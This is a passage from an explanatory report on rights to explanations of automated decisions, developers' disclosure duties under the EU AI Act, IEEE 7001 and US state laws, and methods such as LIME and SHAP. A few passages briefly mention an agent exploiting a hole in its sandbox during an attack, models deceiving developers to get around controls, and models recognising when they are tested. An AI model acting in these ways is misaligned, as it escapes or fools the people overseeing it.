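If the agency tells her that one more point for her district would have been enough, she learns a good deal more. She might correct the district if it is wrong, or ask whether the agency is using it as a stand-in for ethnic origin. But the agency could just as truthfully say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for another year. She would then probably just wait a year, and the question of discrimination would never come up.

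A company that can choose among true counterfactuals can therefore choose the least embarrassing one. The judgment provides some protection. The explanation has to let the applicant understand which of her data the company used, and a letter that mentioned only her address would leave out two of the three factors. Paragraph 62 is also a suggestion to national courts about one type of profiling, not a general rule that a single counterfactual is enough. A cautious company would list all the data it used and say how much changing each item would have affected the decision.

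### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Austrian law protected companies more than the GDPR does. As a rule, it denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law precludes such a blanket exclusion because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

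This procedure also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry about false explanations, because a judge or regulator who receives the disputed material can compare it with what the company told the applicant. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. Applicants can check that their own data is correct, under a different part of Article 15, but checking the explanation takes access to the system and some expertise. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, so they have no general right to the formula or to a year's worth of other people's scores. If the company claims no secret and gives a wrong but plausible account, the applicant may never have cause to complain. CK noticed a problem only because she was refused despite the good score she had been told about.

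The case also supports Edwards and Veale's warning about the burden that individual rights place on ordinary people. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's ruling, which sent the case back to Vienna. The contract in dispute was worth 120 euros a year, and very few people would persist for so long. Later applicants can cite the ruling in a letter, so her persistence helps them more than it can have helped her.

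### Will Article 22 be weakened?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new Article 22 would state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that automates loan refusals faces the objection that a loan officer could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

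Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also seem to have had doubts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from early that year that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. Negotiations continued, and a further text, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), followed in May. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security firm usd expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027. Until then, Article 22 stands as the CJEU interpreted it. The outcome also matters for explanations, because Article 15 refers to Article 22 to define which decisions people can ask about.

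### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Suppose a program ranks job applications, and a recruiter looks briefly at each one and rejects the bottom half. The recruiter may just be deferring to the ranking, but Article 22 may well not apply because a human has considered every case.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to give people affected by automated decisions an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social ministry, trace the article to the European Parliament, which added it in June 2023. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's version contained it. Parliament deliberately made it wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, partly because Article 22 took little account of people's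 tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider it the only provision in the Act that gives affected persons a right in the strict sense.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the full text, which gives the right to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and credit scoring, except for safety components in critical infrastructure. The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

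| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The controller of the personal data | The deployer who took the decision |
| Human involvement | The decision rests solely on automated processing | A human may take the decision, using the system's output |
| Systems covered | Any that process personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
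| What the explanation covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest the decision | Yes, with human intervention, if the decision relies on a contract or consent | None in Article 86 itself |

Because Article 86 concerns the decision as a whole, the recruiter's employer would have to explain both what the program did and how the recruiter used its ranking. This could reveal more than an account of the algorithm, since an honest explanation might show that nobody had ever departed from the ranking.

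Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so where the GDPR entitles someone to an explanation, the GDPR applies instead. Wendehorst and Dorffner point out that the *SCHUFA* ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, since it extended Article 22 of the GDPR to scores that a human or another company then relies on. They still think Article 86 must reach somewhat further, to any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the outcome.

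In one respect, however, Article 86 of the AI Act may cover less than the GDPR. If a phone operator merely buys a score from a credit agency, it is debatable whether the operator is using the agency's AI system, and so whether it is a deployer. The agency does use the system, but does not decide on the contract. *SCHUFA* closed this gap under the GDPR, but the wording of Article 86 could reopen it.

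A provider can also exempt a system from the high-risk category by judging that it does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that Article 86 then no longer applies, although a deployer cannot avoid the article by claiming that it used a high-risk system only in a minor role. The affected person will find it hard to question the provider's judgement. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), amendments in 2026 mean that providers no longer have to enter their reasons for such an exemption in the EU's public database.

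How much detail Article 86 requires is still unsettled. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should guide its interpretation, because the GDPR and the AI Act both require meaningful information and both aim to let people defend their rights. This argument seems right. BEUC also wants explanations to show whether the deployer has broken the AI Act, for example by using a system that nobody had properly validated. The text supports this less clearly, because Article 86 covers the main elements of one decision, and a deployer such as an employer may know little about how the provider tested the system.

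### When does Article 86 take effect?

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, the date from which Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers Article 86 would apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and the new timetable does not mention it, so the right already exists on paper.

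In practice, it is very doubtful that anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A claimant could answer that Annex III names the systems clearly enough, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 expressly if they had wanted to delay it.

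The other obstacle is Article 111 of the amended Act, which is harder to get around. It exempts operators from the Act if their high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system that an employer or bank is using today falls into this group. Together, the two obstacles mean that the first enforceable requests will probably concern decisions made after 2 December 2027 with new or redesigned systems.

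Older systems could stay outside Article 86 for much longer. The European Parliament and Council of the EU state in a recital that once one unit of a model is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling that model unchanged without additional obligations. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86 because another bank had bought the same model in 2026. EDRi warns that this gives providers a reason to release products before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

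People also need to know that a system was involved before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them, but this is one of the postponed duties. For now, someone in the EU who wants an explanation of an automated decision should rely on the GDPR.

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but credit applicants have long had one. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must normally send the applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The notice must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty is the same whether a loan officer, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision.

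Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision. The lender cannot say merely that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the three-factor example, an American lender could write "length of residence" without further explanation. The applicant would not learn how long a residence would have been enough, though she might well learn this under the CJEU's approach.

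For a scorecard, the commentary suggests ways to pick the reasons. A lender can, for instance, select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This is straightforward when each factor has its own points. A neural network combines its inputs in ways that are harder to separate, so the lender needs another method to estimate which factors mattered most.

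The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It cautioned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate. A second circular in 2023 addressed lenders that tick the nearest reason on the official sample form. For example, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where she shops.

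The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the bureau's circulars only interpreted. A lender that could not say why its network refused someone would be in breach whether or not any circular remained in force. The guidance itself offers weak protection, since the bureau can withdraw it whenever its leadership changes its mind. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice.

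The American notice is less detailed than the explanation the GDPR requires, and it covers little beyond credit. But applicants receive it, or at least learn that they can ask for it, without having to know anything about algorithms or data protection. Under the American rule, CK would have had some reason within weeks. That reason might still have been wrong, and a false reason is no easier to detect in a short notice than in a long explanation.

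### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and health care as well as lending. It required companies using automated systems to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and how much the system contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Industry opposed the law from the start. In 2025, the legislature failed to agree on amendments and moved the law's start date from February to June 2026. Because the law's future is unsettled, the 2024 text is better evidence of what lawmakers thought an explanation should contain than of what a Colorado resident can demand today.

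South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under it, affected people should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result. Operators of "high-impact" systems, which include those for loan screening and hiring, must plan how they will explain results. The government announced it would not impose fines for at least a year. Koreans also have an older right under their data protection law to ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

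Like the CJEU's ruling, the South Korean Act requires an explanation of criteria and principles, but the Act requires it only as far as is technically and reasonably possible. A Korean bank that used a neural network it could not interpret could argue that a better explanation was not feasible. In the EU, the same bank would have to find a way to explain the decision or use a system it could explain.

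## What must developers disclose to users, regulators and safety bodies?

Several parties besides a refused applicant may need information about an AI system. The bank that bought the system needs to know how far to trust it, the bank's regulator needs to know whether it is lawful, and whoever investigates a failure needs to find out what happened. The EU's AI Act, an engineering standard for robots and a group of newer rules for the most advanced models all cover what developers should disclose to these parties. Most of the duties concern how the developer built and tested the system.

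### The technical file

For a high-risk system, such as one that scores loan applicants, the AI Act places most of the obligations on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Authorities use this documentation to check whether the system complies, but loan applicants have no right to read it.

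Annex IV of the Act lists what the file must contain. The provider of a loan-scoring network would have to describe where its training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The provider would also have to report how accurate the network is for particular groups of people and whether it might discriminate, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. A European regulator could ask for this file, whereas ProPublica's reporters had to piece together similar figures for COMPAS from public records.

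The provider must describe the system's "general logic", the main design choices and the reasons for them, the objective that guided its design, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last requirement could be very demanding, because parameters in machine learning are normally the weights, and ARC's researchers could not explain a network with 432 of them. Providers will presumably take "parameters" to mean the main inputs or design settings, and a regulator could hardly insist that it means the weights without ruling out most neural networks.

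The "general logic" is easier to supply. A provider could truthfully write that its network takes forty facts about a loan applicant, estimates the probability of default, and was the most accurate of several designs on past loans. This describes the network's purpose and how the provider chose it, but it would be true whether the network relied heavily on the applicant's district or ignored it.

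Smaller companies can fill in a simplified version of the file. The 2026 amendments extended this concession to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros, according to FPF.

### Logs

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, providers must also build high-risk systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems perform after sale. For most of these systems, the Act does not specify which events to record.

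The EU AI Act has more specific logging rules for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Suppose police in an EU country arrested the wrong person after a face match, much as North Dakota's case against Angela Lipps began with a computer match. The suspect's lawyer could use the log to find the photograph behind the match and the officers who approved it, which might well be enough to clear the suspect. The log would not show why the network matched two different people's faces.

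Logs can also miss what the people involved were doing. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. For example, a hiring program's log might record that a recruiter confirmed 200 rejections. Unless it also recorded whether she opened the applications or how long she spent on each one, an auditor could not tell whether she had reviewed them or simply approved the rejections.

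### Does "interpreting" an output mean explaining it?

Articles 13 and 14 come closer to requiring an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that deployers (the organisations that use them) can interpret the output and use it appropriately.

How much this requirement demands depends on what "interpret" means. If the network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.8, a loan officer might interpret it correctly by knowing that about 80% of past borrowers with that score defaulted, and that the score is less reliable for people under 25. The provider can supply this information from its test results. But interpreting the score might also mean knowing why this applicant got 0.8, and the provider would need a method of explaining the network to supply that.

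The rest of Article 13 supports the weaker reading. The instructions for use must always state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must describe its capacity "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" only where applicable, so a provider whose system has no such capacity can argue that it has nothing to describe. The article also ties the appropriate degree of transparency to the duties in one section of the Act, and Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter. A bank could therefore buy a system that satisfies Article 13 and still be unable to give an applicant the explanation it owes her. A careful bank would use the purchase contract to require that the system can support such explanations.

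The duty of human oversight is the best argument for the stronger reading. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people a deployer assigns to oversee a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. An overseer who does not know why the network refused an applicant will often have no good basis for overruling it.

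Even so, the Act requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it refers to the interpretation tools "available", which suggests that providers do not have to invent better ones. Providers can meet its simplest requirements, such as a stop button, without explaining how the system works. For biometric identification, the Act instead requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

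### Why these duties do not apply yet

None of these four articles applies yet. They have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit and hiring. They have been postponed to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, for AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, such as part of a lift or a toy.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that will check compliance as their main reasons. The missing standards matter because they are supposed to give providers technical solutions for meeting duties as vague as "sufficiently transparent". Until they exist, a provider has to guess how much interpretation a regulator will expect.

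### Labels are disclosure, not explanation

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and is probably the transparency rule that ordinary people will notice most. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, about systems that try to recognise their emotions or sort them into biometric categories, and about AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. For certain existing systems, the duty to mark content began only on 2 December 2026.

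These rules require a label disclosing that AI was involved, but not an explanation of how the network produced its output. If a bank's chatbot advises one customer to take out a loan and another to avoid it, both see the same notice. The notice includes no reasons for the advice, though it may make customers more cautious or prompt them to ask for reasons.

### A standard for robots that answer questions

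Engineers have been more ambitious about explanation than legislators have. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard for autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The draft covers robots, self-driving vehicles, and software such as chatbots and loan-recommendation systems. The finished version is the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, or IEEE 7001-2021 (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). It is binding only if a law or contract adopts it.

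The aim was to make transparency testable. The draft names five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience it sets levels from 0 to 5, and an assessor decides whether a system has the feature that a level requires. The levels for two of the audiences follow, in the shortened form that Winfield and colleagues give for robots.

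| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that captures the surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
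| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels are cumulative for investigators but not for users. A robot at level 4 for investigators has everything in the rows above, while a manufacturer could offer users the "why" function without an interactive manual.

Levels 3 and 4 for users are the clearest demands for explanation in any of the rules for developers. Level 3 concerns one past action, while Level 4 concerns hypothetical situations. Winfield and colleagues give the example of someone asking a care robot what it would do if she fell down or forgot her medicine. The answers would help her predict the robot's behaviour and so feel safer around it. Such answers are very close to what simulation-based introspection is meant to provide.

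The requirement is brief, and the shortened version does not say how many kinds of question the robot must handle or how often its answers must be right. A wrong answer could do harm if, for example, a user stopped wearing her alarm because the robot had assured her that it would call for help if she fell. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of "honest" information relevant to the causes of an action, which would exclude an answer that merely sounds reassuring. But an assessor who only checks whether the robot has a "what if" function would not discover that its answers were false. To find that out, someone would have to stage a fall and see what the robot did.

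The working group discussed whether a contextualised explanation is desirable at all, since the system has to interpret its own behaviour to produce one and may introduce errors that a plain log would not contain. Winfield and colleagues also mention evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model. They accept that levels 3 and 4 went beyond what robots could do at the time, and that deep neural networks were an acute problem. They still think it is worthwhile to assess systems that learn, because an assessment exposes the gaps.

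A manufacturer can comply with the standard without attempting any of this, because the minimum is level 1 for a single audience. A robot with a suitable manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each audience, and they want an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels a system needs. In one of their two fictional examples, a robot teddy bear equipped with cameras and a chatbot reaches levels 1 and 2 for users. In the other, the maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner also chooses levels 1 and 2, because the machine has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. Those levels seem sensible for the vacuum cleaner but are more worrying for the bear, which talks with a child who may come to believe that it cares.

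### A flight recorder for robots

The investigators' levels come from aviation, where the flight recorder has helped make air travel very safe. In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an equivalent, which they called an "ethical black box". The draft standard requires such a recorder but includes little detail about its design.

How hard it is to build depends on the level. A log of sensor readings and movements is technically easy to build. Level 3 was harder in 2021 because a standard format existed for cars but not for robots in general. Level 4 requires access to the inside of the robot's control system, which manufacturers do not normally provide.

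Level 4 also assumes that the robot has reasons that a recorder can store. If a care robot follows explicit rules, its log might show that it returned to its charger instead of delivering medicine because its battery was below 10%. If a neural network made the choice, the recorder could store the battery reading and the score the network gave each option. An investigator would see which option scored highest and by how much, but would still have to work out why. The problem doesn't arise for the hospital vacuum cleaner, which is only taken to level 3 on the ground that it has few behaviours and does not learn. Level 4 would be most useful for robots that do learn, but it will also be hardest to meet for those robots.

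### The law on general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect these rules. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, obtaining access to a model or ordering its recall, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

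Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and, on request, give that documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for the few models advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning one that could affect public health, security or society on a large scale. Their providers must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior.

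A code of practice supplies the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it and signing is voluntary. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A provider that has not signed must still comply with the two articles and show its compliance some other way.

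The Code's transparency chapter is mostly a form. The provider records the model's architecture, size, training method, data and energy use, and keeps the form for ten years. A company building on the model can ask for the relevant parts and should normally receive them within 14 days. Even a complete and accurate form might not help anyone understand why the model gave a particular answer.

### Model reports and outside evaluators

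*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a company to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases an advanced model, or shortly afterwards if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what would undermine that justification. It must also include the test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the company from picking only flattering examples. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, nothing relevant about the model has changed. The public may get a summary, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

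In addition to the company's own testing, independent evaluators who don't depend on the company financially must test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, more outside researchers should get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, and the company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

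The chapter says that researchers who test a model after its release should be able to read any written reasoning it produces before its answer, even when ordinary users cannot. It also gives examples of good practice, such as removing training data that might make the reasoning unfaithful and telling the AI Office if the reasoning has become harder for people to read. These are only examples, so a company can sign the Code without doing either. The Code also does not establish that written reasoning reveals a model's actual reasons, which would require evidence about how models behave.

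Samwald and colleagues ask for even less information about the model's internals. Evaluators should get access to activations, the numbers that neurons pass to one another during a computation, but only "as appropriate". No measure obliges a company to explain how its model works. A long list of possible sources of risk includes a lack of suitable explainability, weak security and a large number of users. It also includes a model's ability to reason about itself and to know when someone is testing it. Samwald and colleagues therefore treat a model's self-knowledge as a possible danger, and do not mention that it might also help make a model transparent.

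The Code comes closest to requiring an explanation after something has gone wrong. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or within ten days if somebody has died. A later report must include a "root cause analysis" covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safety measures. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the company could probably satisfy this by showing that an agent had received a certain instruction and found a hole in its sandbox. Explaining why the agent exploited the hole would improve the analysis, but the Code requires only what the company knows, and a company that never studied its model's internals would know very little about that.

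### California's first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the main duties of these large developers are to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year, send the state their assessments of those risks, and protect whistleblowers. They must also publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

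These duties concern developers' processes and test results, but one type of reportable incident depends on what happens inside a model. Developers must tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. They may need to read the model's reasoning to distinguish deception from an ordinary mistake, but the law does not require them to keep that reasoning readable.

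The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, view the law more favorably, as a means of producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the results, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

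After a year, ARI's criticism still has force. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also leave basic questions open, such as how detailed a company's plan should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Their case for the law is that it was a first step, taken when nobody knew which rules would work, and the incidents of 2026 have since made the risks much less hypothetical. That is a fair reason to have passed the law but a weaker reason to rely on it, since a published plan is of limited use to a regulator who cannot find out whether the company follows it.

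### New York and the federal government

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and that a new office in the state's financial regulator would oversee them. The duties were due to start in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. It cites legislation in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws in California and New York.

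CSIS notes that the federal government has opposed the states' attempts to regulate advanced models because it fears that too much regulation would hold back AI development. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will supply evidence for federal policy.

A federal law could answer ARI's complaint about verification by giving government evaluators direct access to advanced models, so they would not have to rely on what companies choose to publish. The evaluators might also learn more about how a model works, if the company's own researchers understand it. But a government could still approve or block a model based on test results alone, without asking for any explanation of its outputs.

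### How few duties require an explanation

The table sets out what each of these rules requires by way of reasons for a system's outputs.

| Rule | Who informs whom | Main subject | Reasons for an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider informs authorities | Process and model | General logic only |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Logs inform providers, deployers and authorities | Events during use | None |
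| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider informs deployer and its overseers | Model and decisions | Enough to interpret the output, which may not mean reasons |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider and deployer inform the public | Whether AI was involved | None |
| IEEE 7001, users' levels 3 and 4 | Robot informs user | Decisions, past and hypothetical | Yes, if the manufacturer chooses these levels |
| IEEE 7001, investigators' level 4 | Robot's log informs investigators | Decisions | Yes, if the manufacturer chooses this level |
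| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, with the Code | Provider informs the AI Office, evaluators and other companies | Process and model | Causes of serious incidents, as far as known |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer informs the state and the public | Process | None |

Only the IEEE standard clearly requires routine disclosure of the reasons for a system's decisions, and only at levels that manufacturers can skip. The omission elsewhere is partly deliberate, because legislators wanted duties that companies could meet. A company can always document how it tested a model, but nobody can yet fully explain a large network. For some purposes the omission does little harm, since a regulator looking for discrimination should usually start with test results.

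The GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of fully automated decisions, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act will eventually cover many others. The deployer that must explain a decision often did not build the system, and the rules for developers do not clearly guarantee it an explanation to pass on. It will usually have to produce one itself using a post-hoc method.

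## How well do the standard explanation methods describe a network's decisions?

Most post-hoc methods run the network on altered inputs and build an explanation from the results. The best known, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, can give explanations of the same decision that seem to contradict one another even though each is correct by its own method's definition. Experiments have also found that some popular methods produce explanations that hardly depend on the network.

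### A refusal with a known formula

It is easier to judge an explanation when the right answer is known. Suppose a network has learned to score loan applicants by this formula:

Score = 20A + 20B + 10C + 30AB

A is 1 if the applicant has a stable income, B is 1 if she has low debt, and C is 1 if she has no late payments. Otherwise each is 0. The last term is an interaction, which adds 30 points only if she has both a stable income and low debt. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 60.

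| | Late payments | No late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stable income nor low debt | 0 | 10 |
| Low debt only | 20 | 30 |
| Stable income only | 20 | 30 |
| Stable income and low debt | 70 | 80 |

One applicant has a stable income and no late payments, but high debt. She scores 30 and the bank refuses her. In a real network the formula would be hidden among thousands of weights, so an explanation method would have to work from the scores.

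### LIME: a simple formula for similar cases

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) finds a simple formula that approximates the network's output for inputs close to the one being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to work on any model without examining its internals.

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the score.
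3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the applicant.
4. Find the simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that best fits the recorded scores.

The best fit is the formula with the smallest total of weight × (network's score − formula's score)², within a limit on the formula's complexity.

In the credit example, a simplified version of LIME could try all eight combinations and halve a copy's weight for every fact that differs from the applicant's. The best-fitting formula is then roughly −7 + 30A + 40B + 10C. The bank could tell the applicant that low debt would have been worth about 40 points, more than anything else, but the true figure for her is 50. The estimate would be exactly 50 if only the copies with a single change were counted, and 35 if all eight were counted equally, so it depends on how someone chooses to weight the copies.

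Even the version that is exactly right for this applicant, 20A + 50B + 10C, is wrong for others. It gives 60 points, enough for a loan, to someone with low debt and no late payments but an unstable income, while the network gives that person 30.

Ribeiro and colleagues got good results in their own tests of LIME. They trained models that used at most ten words to judge whether a book or DVD review was positive, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

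LIME can expose a crude error. The word test is weaker evidence about large networks, because its models were simple enough for the researchers to know the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a network behaves in a complicated way even for very similar inputs, there may be no faithful simple formula. LIME also makes its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this randomness as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

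### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score among her features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) took the calculation from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings according to what each member contributed.

The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. A feature's effect may depend on which others have already switched, so the calculation averages over every possible order. For feature i out of n features, the result is:

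φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The baseline is someone with none of the three advantages, who scores 0. Switching to a stable income adds 20 points in every order, and switching to no late payments adds 10. The applicant and the baseline both have high debt, so debt gets a Shapley value of 0. The values add up to 30, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

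If the baseline is instead someone with all three advantages, who scores 80, the applicant differs only in her debt, so debt gets the whole gap of −50. Both answers follow from the formula. A bank that used the all-zero baseline could truthfully report that the applicant's debt had a Shapley value of zero, although reducing it was the only single change that would have got her the loan.

In practice, the baseline is usually a set of past records. If each of the three facts is true of half of past applicants, independently of the others, the average score is 32.5. Switching to high debt lowers the score by 17.5 points if income has not yet switched and by 25 if it has. Each case occurs in half the orders, so debt is assigned the average, −21.25. Income is assigned 13.75 and late payments 5. The three values add up to −2.5, which is the score of 30 minus the average of 32.5.

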